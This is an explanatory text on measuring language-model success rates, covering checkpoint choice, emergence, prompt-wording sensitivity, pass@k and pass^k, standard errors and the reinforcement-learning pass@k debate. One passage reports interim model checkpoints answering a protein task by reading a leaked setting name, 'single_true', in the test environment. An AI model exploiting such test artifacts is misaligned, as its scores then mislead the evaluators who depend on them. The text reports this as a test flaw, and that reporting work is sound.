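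Choosing the best checkpoint has the opposite effect from averaging. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. According to Nishida and colleagues, developers commonly select the checkpoint with the highest validation score. That is a sensible way to pick a model, but the developer should then test the chosen checkpoint on new tasks and publish that result.

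### Why 8% is true of neither model

Averaging works for neighbouring checkpoints because their scores vary around nearly the same level. The invented early checkpoint, however, succeeded in 1% of its runs and the released model in 15% of its valid runs. Pooling these runs gives 64 successes in 800, the same 8% as before, but neither model succeeds at that rate.

The pooled figure also depends on how often the team ran each version, so it can change even if neither model does. If the team had run the early checkpoint 100 times, with one success, the figure would be 12.2%. With 4,000 runs and 40 successes, it would be 2.3%.

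The team should report the two versions separately, because a customer who always gets the released model should expect a rate of 15%. The pooled rate of 8% would be the right estimate for a service as a whole if the company sent half of its requests to each version and the requests resembled the 20 tasks.

### Abilities that appear late in training

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed absent in smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

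*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how scoring can create a sudden jump in benchmark results. If a model's underlying score Z improves smoothly, but a benchmark counts the task as passed only when Z reaches a threshold, the result goes from 0 to 1 at that threshold.

Long tasks have a similar effect because small errors add up, as they did on the Tower of Hanoi. If a program needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 79% of the time will succeed in about 1% of runs, while a model that gets each step right 91% of the time will succeed in about 15%. The difference between the invented early checkpoint and the released model could therefore come from a modest improvement at every step.

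A continuous measure can show progress that pass/fail grades miss. Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual scores with the probability a model gave the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, this raised the ratio of differences between models to noise between checkpoints from 2.0 to 41.8. On 90% of the benchmarks, it also improved predictions of how larger models would rank. But a model can give the correct program a higher probability and still fail to write one that works, so the measure is more useful to developers than to customers.

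Later research has shown that scoring explains only some of the jumps. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings during single training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found such changes in the probability of the correct token, a measure with no threshold. Their timing was partly random, so a model trained again from different starting parameters could acquire the same ability earlier or later.

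Gradual progress can suddenly start to matter to users. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the argument that passing a relevant baseline, such as random guessing, is a meaningful jump, even if the score is continuous. A tester whose last checkpoint comes just before that point may see no sign of the ability in pass/fail results.

### What early results do support

Results from early checkpoints are good evidence about how a model developed. The invented team can truthfully say that the success rate rose from 1% to 15% between the early checkpoint and release. But two measurements can't show whether the rise was gradual or sudden. To find out, the team would have to run the same tasks in the same harness on several checkpoints in between.

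Early results can also help forecast an ability that a model doesn't have yet. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gave OpenLLaMA checkpoints extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker checkpoints than before. With more data for the extra training, it appeared in even weaker ones. The researchers used this shift to estimate when the ability would appear without the extra training. They treated the estimate as uncertain, and the later finding that timing is partly random is another reason to give a range.

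More recent work looks for warning signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tracked a component in the Pythia models that attends to the previous token and that induction heads depend on. At 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could still barely copy, the component's signal was already about ten times the baseline. It gave an earlier warning than the best possible threshold on training loss, the model's prediction error, in four of five sets of checkpoints. The researchers' preregistered prediction was wrong about both measures, as the signal came earlier and training loss gave a better warning than they expected. The method requires knowing which component to watch, which is much harder for an ability such as repairing software.

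Forecasting a base model's performance after post-training requires particular caution. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of base models was a poor match for the ranking of the same models after fine-tuning. A team that tests two base models and keeps the one that scores higher may therefore discard the model that would have become the better assistant.

Early checkpoints can also reveal faults in a test. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a task in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some interim checkpoints inferred that only one does from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained the phrase "single_true". The released model scored 0% on this task, so its score alone would not have revealed the leak. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because of the leak.

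## Which prompts to sample

Changing the prompts can change the success rate even when the checkpoint and harness stay the same. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a benchmark score as the joint product of the test items, prompts, sampling settings, grading rule and model, plus noise. The invented model's 15% is therefore its success rate on the 20 tasks as the team happened to word them.

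### Three sets of prompts

Suppose the team picks one of the tasks on which the released model succeeded in 3 of 20 valid runs, writes four more wordings of the request, and runs each new wording 20 times.

| Wording | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 11 | 55% |
| 4 | 5 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 5% |

If the team had started with wording 2, this task would have looked like the 13 that the model never solved.

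To combine these results, the team has to decide how much each wording counts. If wording i has success rate sᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the overall rate is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

An evaluator who wants to know what usually happens should weight each wording by how often users send it. If 60% of customers use wording 1, 30% use wording 5 and 10% use wording 3, the weighted rate is 16%. The simplest way to get these weights right is to draw requests at random from usage logs, typos included, before grading anything.

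The tester could also sample from all reasonable wordings, meaning those that would tell a competent programmer what to do. With equal weights, the five wordings average 20%. Sampling this way comes closest to measuring what the model does when it works properly, because it leaves out garbled requests and doesn't favor the wording the tester thought of first. A model that works properly should also do about equally well on all reasonable wordings, so a range from 0% to 55% suggests a fault in the model or the grader. However, nobody can list every reasonable wording, so the result depends on who wrote the sample.

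The third option is to use only the wording that works best, which here gives 55%. This shows what the model can do. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends this option for companies that build a model into a product with a fixed prompt, since those companies can choose the prompt. For developers reporting on a new model, the paper recommends the average over many wordings.

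### Why the best wording looks better than it is

The 55% is probably too high, because luck helps decide which wording scores highest, as it does when developers pick the best of several checkpoints. Even if all five wordings had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score about 31% on average and the worst about 10%. With 50 equally good wordings, the best would average about 42%.

Wording 3 succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Its true success rate is almost certainly above 20%, because a wording with that rate would do this well less than once in a thousand times. But its true rate could plausibly be 45%, since a wording with that rate would do this well about a quarter of the time.

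The team should therefore run wording 3 again and report only the new runs. If it succeeds in 9 of 20 new runs, the team should report 45%. Pooling all 40 runs would give 50%, but that includes the runs used to choose the wording. If the company also wants to use the wording for other tasks, the team needs to test it on new tasks as well, because a prompt that works on one task may not work on another. Mizrahi and colleagues likewise advise developers to confirm the best wording on new examples.

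### How testers vary format and wording

The main methods date from 2023 and 2024, and the scores in those studies come from models that are now long out of date.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. They specified which separators, spacing, capitalization and ways of numbering options were permitted, so a program could generate many layouts with the same meaning. They then tested a random sample of layouts and reported the spread, the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst. To limit testing, the program used half its runs to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst, concentrating on the likeliest candidates.

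With ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference for the model LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues had an AI model write new instructions, either by rephrasing an existing one or by first describing the task and then writing instructions for it. A person checked the results and removed any that were wrong for the task, which left about 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. The researchers then ran each instruction on 100 examples.

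The same edit could help one model and hurt another. In a request for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. A model's score with its best wording could also be far above its average across wordings. On a rhyming task, Vicuna-13B's scores were 74% and 15%, respectively.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, used a stricter check of its rewrites. An AI model rewrote each of 285 prompts under instructions to keep every fact, number and option. Two judges then checked that each rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints, was natural English and really differed in wording. The study dropped any rewrite that failed a check instead of repairing it. On the 262 remaining prompts, the rewording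 caused no reliable change in the behaviour of four models, though the authors caution that other rewordings might.

### Estimating many scores from a few runs

Testing 100 wordings on every question takes 100 times as many runs as testing one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that needs fewer runs. It adapts a statistical method for exams that separates pupils' ability from the difficulty of the questions, treating each wording as a pupil.

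1. Draw up a table with a row for each wording and a column for each question.
2. Choose a small share of the cells to run, so that every wording and every question gets about the same number of runs.
3. From the results, estimate a quality θᵢ for each wording and a difficulty βⱼ for each question. The model's chance of answering question j correctly with wording i is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).
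4. Use this formula to fill in the empty cells, then average each row and sort the averages.

The chance is 50% when θ equals β and 73% when θ is larger than β by 1. More elaborate versions also use features of the wordings, so that results for one wording help predict results for similar wordings.

Polo and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores across wordings. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile (the score that only 5% of wordings fall below) as what a novice user would get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve. On MMLU, they could estimate such quantiles accurately for 100 wordings using only as many runs as testing two wordings in full. Estimating the extreme quantiles took more runs than estimating the median. A program generated the wordings, so the novice and expert labels may not fit real users. The 5% quantile describes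 novices only if they tend to write prompts like the ones that scored worst.

In its simplest form, the formula also assumes that a better wording helps on every question. But Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four openly available models and found that a single wording was rarely the best for all examples. The match between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples. PromptEval's averages are therefore safer to use than its predictions for a particular question.

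### How much wording matters for newer models

Some of the sensitivity to wording in the older studies came from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt wordings and graded the answers first by rigid rules, then with an AI judge that assessed their meaning. On ARC-Challenge, switching to the AI judge cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across wordings from 28 percentage points to 0.5, and made the ranking of the four open models much more stable. A rule-based grader could do equally well if it recognized equivalent answers, as the one for maths problems did.

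This also applies to the studies by Sclar and Mizrahi, since both relied largely on rigid grading. But individual answers can change even when the averages are stable. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 wordings, and only 52% did on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond. Rewording an AI judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this changed which answer two small models preferred on two or three of ten questions.

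Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that prompt style had little effect on eight reasoning models. Each model answered 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance test under three prompts: the question alone, the question with detailed instructions to reason like an expert, and the question with an order to reply with one letter only. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. Six of the models scored 93% or more, which left little room for a better prompt to help. The two small models scored about 57% and 63%, so they had plenty of room to improve, but their results varied too much to rule out a modest effect.

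*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, provides the strongest evidence that wording still matters. It altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each type.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |

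These drops are probably somewhat too large. Picking the worst change exaggerates a loss just as picking the best wording exaggerates a success rate, and with one run per prompt, some of the difference is chance. However, Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by an AI may be unusually easy for models because they standardize the language, so people's own rewordings could lower success rates more.

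These results suggest that a sensible paraphrase now changes a strong model's average score much less than the early studies implied, at least if the grader is flexible and the model has time to reason. Typos have a larger effect than paraphrases. An evaluator who tests only clean paraphrases may therefore estimate the model's score on reasonable wordings well but overestimate its score on the prompts users send.

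### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models get simple questions right every time. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants, which may rename things, reorder the text or alter a picture. More than half the questions include an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

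The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To count as reliable on a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question correctly in four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 86% by that standard, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The reliability score is strict because it is the chance that four runs drawn from each question's six are all correct. One failure in a family's 24 runs lowers its score to one third, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of that question's six runs leave out the failure.

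Even so, the scores are higher than they would be if failures were independent. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each run would then get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The failures instead cluster on particular questions. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would miss the problem three times out of four.

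Different models often fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three questions had 11 failures combined. This isn't purely an effect of wording, since variants can also change the picture and the correct answer. Visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rigid grading probably doesn't explain the failures, because another AI model reviewed the wrong answers and flagged only about 3% as possibly correct.

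### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Kelly and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty to AI, so the 86% does not measure how reliable these models are on ordinary simple questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. The failure also had to look absurd to a human reviewer. The researchers state that the questions are not a uniform sample of everyday requests.

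An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can change a score. Suppose a model always answers 950 of 1,000 simple questions correctly and has an 80% chance of answering each of the other 50 correctly. Its success rate on the full set is 99%. A tester runs each question four times and keeps those with at least one failure, which will be about 30 questions. The model will be right about 66% of the time in the runs used to choose these questions, and about 80% of the time in fresh runs of them.

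Fresh runs therefore correct the part of the error that comes from bad luck, but they can't bring the score back to 99%, because the easy questions are gone. To recover that figure, the tester would need to know how many questions were discarded and how the model does on them. Humanity's First Exam avoids the error from bad luck, since the researchers made new runs and 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions. But it is still missing the easy questions, which probably makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of simple questions.

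Selection can also affect comparisons between models. Of the seven models that screened the variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the test contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models, which may have helped OpenAI's models take the top two places. But models from different companies often fail the same questions, so the advantage may be small.

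The human score, by contrast, is inflated. The researchers removed every question that fewer than three of four people answered correctly, then calculated the score from those same answers. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, compared with 80.3% across all 315 candidate questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, used a harsher filter. Its creators rejected any question that an AI model answered correctly, which is why the first scores were so low (University of Sydney, 2026). Those scores could not show how often models failed on expert questions in general. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* advises people to base their own tests on the work they need done.

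For the same reason, the invented team should state how it chose its 20 tasks. If it drew them at random from customers' requests, 15% estimates the success rate customers will get. If it picked tasks that an earlier model had failed, customers will probably see a higher rate, but the team can't work out how much higher from this batch.

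## Calculating and reporting success rates

Once the hypothetical team has decided which runs are valid, it can still calculate several success rates from the same 400 runs, including 4%, 15%, 27% and 35%. All are correct, but each measures something different about repeated attempts.

| Measure | What it estimates | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The chance that one run succeeds | What can a user who asks once expect? |
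| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | Do retries help someone who can tell which run worked? |
| pass^k | The chance that all k runs succeed | Can a user rely on the model every time? |

Each measure is an average over tasks. When k is 1, all three are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, and pass^k falls or stays the same.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a task has n runs, of which c succeeded. Imagine picking k of these runs at random, without picking any run twice. There are C(n, k) possible selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A selection contains no success only if all k runs come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) selections like that. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore

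pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, C(n − c, k) is zero and the estimate is 100%. Similarly, pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of selections of k runs in which every run succeeded.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the team repeated the whole experiment many times. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any selection of k runs has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing no success, so averaging over all selections doesn't change the expected value.

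A common shortcut substitutes the observed rate c/n for p in the formulas 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that for pass^k this amounts to picking runs with replacement, so the same run can count more than once. On average, the shortcut makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low. For a task with three successes in 20 runs, it gives a pass@5 of 56%, while the unbiased estimate is 60%.

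### The 400 valid runs

| Tasks | Successes in 20 runs | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 80% | 100% | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| 13 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 20 | | 15% | 27% | 4% |

On each of the four tasks with three successes, 6,188 of the 15,504 possible selections of five runs contain only failures, which leaves the 60% that include a success. The three best tasks had four failures each, so any five runs include a success. The average over all 20 tasks is (3 × 100% + 4 × 60%) / 20, or about 27%.

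The model solved 7 of the 20 tasks at least once in 20 runs, so its pass@20 is 35%. Of the three figures given at the start, 15% is the pass@1 and 7 of 20 is the pass@20 for the same runs.

The formula has to be applied to each task before the results are averaged. Applying it to the overall success rate gives 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, which is twice the correct pass@5. That figure would be right only if the model succeeded 15% of the time on every task. The team should publish the number of successes on each task so that readers can calculate all three measures for any k up to 20.

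### Thinkingbox

In August 2026, researchers from Microsoft and several universities published Thinkingbox, a benchmark where these measures produce very different rankings. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which include refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. In each run, the agent talks to a simulated user and works with a company's records. Software then compares the final records with the correct ones. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task and counted system errors as failures.

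| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Claude Opus 5 came first on pass@1 and pass^20 but only ninth on pass@20, where Kimi-K3 came first. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 129. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and never passed another 147.

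The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues used the shortcut for pass^20. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is simply the share of tasks that a model passed every time. The shortcut also gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The researchers preferred it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, and so shows little difference between models on hard tasks. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but 13.4% is the better estimate of how reliable Kimi-K3 is. (The published figure for Claude Opus 5 equals 241 out of 507, so it appears to be the unbiased estimate, unlike the others.)

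A business could not easily turn Kimi-K3's 93.9% into completed work. The researchers reset the records before every attempt, but a company can't undo a mistaken refund as easily. It would also have trouble telling which attempt had worked, since 81% of the 79,853 failed runs in one analysis ended normally after the agent had changed the records at least once. To benefit from retries, the company would need a copy of its records to run the attempts on and a reliable check of the result.

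Pass^20 measures the chance that a model passes the same task in all 20 attempts. If Claude Opus 5 instead attempted 20 different tasks, each drawn at random from the benchmark, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. The published pass^20 of 47.5% is much higher because when the model passes a task once, it often passes it every time.

### Why runs of the same task are not independent evidence

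Any of these figures needs a standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to be from the true value. If the team treats its 400 valid runs as independent, the standard error of the 15% is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. However, the team tested only 20 tasks. Running the same task again tells it more about that task but very little about other tasks.

To group the runs by task, the team calculates a success rate for each of the 20 tasks and treats these rates as its data. Three of the rates are 80%, four are 15% and thirteen are 0%, so their standard deviation is 28.7 points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 6.4 points. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from about 2% to 28%, compared with 11% to 19% without grouping.

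Milletarì and Kundu explain the difference with a hierarchical model, which treats an evaluation as two random draws. The first picks a task from a larger population of tasks, and the second determines whether a run of that task succeeds. With M tasks, the standard error is

√((V + W) / M),

where V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance that comes from running each task a limited number of times. More runs reduce W but leave V unchanged.

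For the invented batch, V is about 0.080 and W about 0.003. Doing 100 times as many runs of the same 20 tasks would lower the standard error only from 6.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Spreading the original 400 runs over 80 similar tasks, with five runs each, would lower it to about 3.4 points.

If the team wants only the success rate on these 20 tasks, V doesn't matter and the standard error is about 1.1 points. The figure of 1.8 is therefore too high for these tasks and much too low for tasks in general. It would be right if each of the 400 runs had used a different task.

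Milletarì and Kundu also simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 when they did not. Reports of real benchmarks still often ignore this grouping, although the underlying statistics are well established. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks. They report a pass@1 of 43.5% for GPT-5.4, with a margin of 3.3 points calculated as if every run were independent. Their figures imply a margin of about 5 points if the runs are grouped by task. They also report a pass^3 of 29.2%.

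The hierarchical model assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the population of interest. If the team chose 20 tasks from one customer's project, it can't use either formula to estimate how the AI model would do for other customers. When two AI models run the same tasks, the team should calculate the difference on each task and then average the differences, because both models tend to score lower on harder tasks.

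### Zero successes in 20 runs

The usual formula for a standard error doesn't work for the 13 tasks that the model never solved. With an observed success rate of 0%, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that 20 failures are enough to prove the task impossible for the model.

A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making 20 failures in a row very unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

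p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

The 95% upper limit is therefore about 14%. For a larger number of runs, n, the limit is approximately 3/n, so the team would need about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%.

If the team pools the 13 tasks that had no successes in 260 runs, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1.1%. That limit applies to each task only if all 13 have the same success rate. If one task had a rate of 10% and the other twelve were impossible, the average rate would be only 0.8%, and 20 failures in a row on the solvable task would still be plausible.

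The team also pooled these tasks because they had no successes, which can make the upper limit too low. Suppose all 20 tasks had a true success rate of 10%. Two or three of them would probably have no successes in 20 runs each. Pooling two such tasks would give zero successes in 40 runs and an upper limit of 7%, which is below the true rate. Pooling is safer when the team has a reason to group the tasks that doesn't depend on the results, such as a shared programming language.

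### More attempts than the team made

A customer who can make 100 attempts per task might ask for the model's pass@100. The estimator can't calculate this from 20 runs, because it would have to select 100 different ones. The team could make more runs or extrapolate, but extrapolating requires an assumption about the tasks the model hasn't solved in any run so far.

If the 13 failed tasks are impossible for the model, pass@100 will be about 35%, the same as pass@20. If the model can solve each of them 1% of the time, pass@100 will be about 76%. We can't tell from 20 runs per task which is right, since a model with a 1% success rate would still fail all 260 runs 7% of the time. A smooth curve through pass@1, pass@5 and pass@20 adds no information about these tasks, even if it looks convincing. Milletarì and Kundu cite a 2026 paper on this problem, Pahan Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation is an assumption*.

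Extrapolating pass^k is just as risky. A model that succeeds 97% of the time has a 54% chance of passing 20 runs in a row but a 5% chance of passing 100. So even the 241 Thinkingbox tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed every time may include many that it would fail at least once in 100 runs.

### The Bayesian alternative

In October 2025, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, proposed replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a description of how likely each success rate is before any runs, and updates it with the results. Their standard prior is uniform, which means that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the average of the updated distribution is

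(c + 1) / (n + 2).

For a task with no successes in 20 runs, this method gives an estimated success rate of 4.5% and a 95% probability that the rate is below 13%. Unlike the usual standard error, it still shows uncertainty when all runs fail or all succeed. It can also handle partial credit, where a run may earn one of several grades.

The choice of prior matters a great deal when most runs fail. For the invented batch, a uniform prior gives an average success rate of 18.2%, with a 95% interval of about 15.5% to 21%. The observed 15% lies just outside that interval because each of the 13 tasks with no successes contributes 4.5% instead of 0%. A uniform prior is a poor fit for a model that fails every run on most tasks.

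Hariri and colleagues suggest that an older version of a model could provide a better prior. But in the invented batch, using the early checkpoint's 400 runs as the prior would lower the estimate to 10%, which isn't accurate for either version.

With a uniform prior and equal numbers of runs, the Bayesian estimate always ranks models in the same order as pass@1. Hariri and colleagues tested 11 models 80 times on four sets of maths problems, then measured how many runs each method needed before its ranking settled. On one set, the Bayesian method needed about 44 runs on average and the pass@k methods about 70. On another, the averages were 27 and 49. But the target was the ranking by average success after 80 runs, and pass@8 measures something else. Thinkingbox shows that a model can rank high on one measure and low on another without any error in either.

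Their most useful advice is to report intervals and not to declare a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. The intervals apply only to the tasks in the test, so a claim about new tasks still needs the hierarchical model.

### The dispute over large k

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the outputs that led to correct answers more probable. This usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it also gives models new reasoning abilities. Much of the disagreement is about what pass@k measures when k is large.

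*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on maths, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

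Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128. For example, a model that solves every problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@128 of 99.9%. If training raises its success rate to 80% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found that, in a set of problems from a 2024 maths competition, the original models could solve almost all the ones that the trained models solved. For two of these problems, they measured the probability the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that it would have been likely to produce similar ones. They concluded that the reasoning was already present in the original models and that training only made it easier to find.

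Critics replied that with enough attempts a model can find the right answer by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The untrained model reached a pass@k of 100% on them with 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among the 30 answers would give a 97% chance of being right at least once in just 100 attempts. For the same reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons.

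Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, though the researchers checked only a few problems by hand.

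**Checking the reasoning.** *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning before it (the chain of thought) are correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its original version at every k up to 1,024.

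Wen and colleagues used an AI model to judge the reasoning and checked the judge by hand. The judge's mistakes matter more as k, the number of attempts, grows. Suppose a model reaches correct answers through bad reasoning in 5% of attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of those. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of being a false success, but the chance of at least one false success in 1,024 attempts is 64%. A judge could also be too strict with the original model's untidy reasoning.

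There is a mathematical argument that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more common, provided that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than bad reasoning does. This would explain why reasoning becomes more reliable, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is new. The improvement also doesn't always occur. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested models on problems with images and found that rewarding correct answers raised accuracy, but not the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the model's reasoning.

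**Requiring a minimum rate.** Dragoi and colleagues instead count the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ, a threshold the evaluator chooses. They call this Cover@τ. For the invented model, it is 35% for thresholds up to 15%, 15% for thresholds above 15% and up to 80%, and 0% for thresholds above 80%.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). When k is 1, all thresholds have equal weight, and the average for the invented model is 0.15 × 35% + 0.65 × 15%, or 15%. When k is 20, thresholds below 15% have 96% of the weight. For large k, pass@k therefore mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds at a task, and barely depends on how often it does.

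Raising the threshold can reverse a ranking. On new types of problem from five areas of maths, Dragoi and colleagues found that an untrained model reached a success rate of 80% on only 1.1% of the problems, while its best trained version did so on 23.3%. The evaluator still has to choose the threshold τ, and the right choice depends on the use, as it does in accounts that define ability as a good enough chance of success.

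Research from 2026 supports both sides of the dispute. In the Thinkingbox data, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found no significant difference at k = 5 and almost none at k = 20. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the fall in pass@k as a real loss and traces it to problems that the original model solved only occasionally and the trained model no longer solves.

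Other studies found gains that extra attempts by the original model could not match:

- In *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to do multi-step tasks, the trained model scored higher with two attempts than the original did with 16.
- *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) looked at 31 requests for pictures with objects in a particular arrangement. The original model failed all 32 attempts at each request, and the trained model succeeded 93% of the time.
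- In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when researchers applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint. When they first trained the checkpoint on example answers, it mainly made existing successes more frequent.

The results are mixed partly because a model learns from its own successful attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves gives it no success to learn from. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a theoretical study, shows that in the worst case a large improvement over the original model can require an exponential number of checked attempts. But a model may already have the separate skills a problem requires. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine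 such skills in new ways, and argues that the effect of training depends on what the original model could already do.

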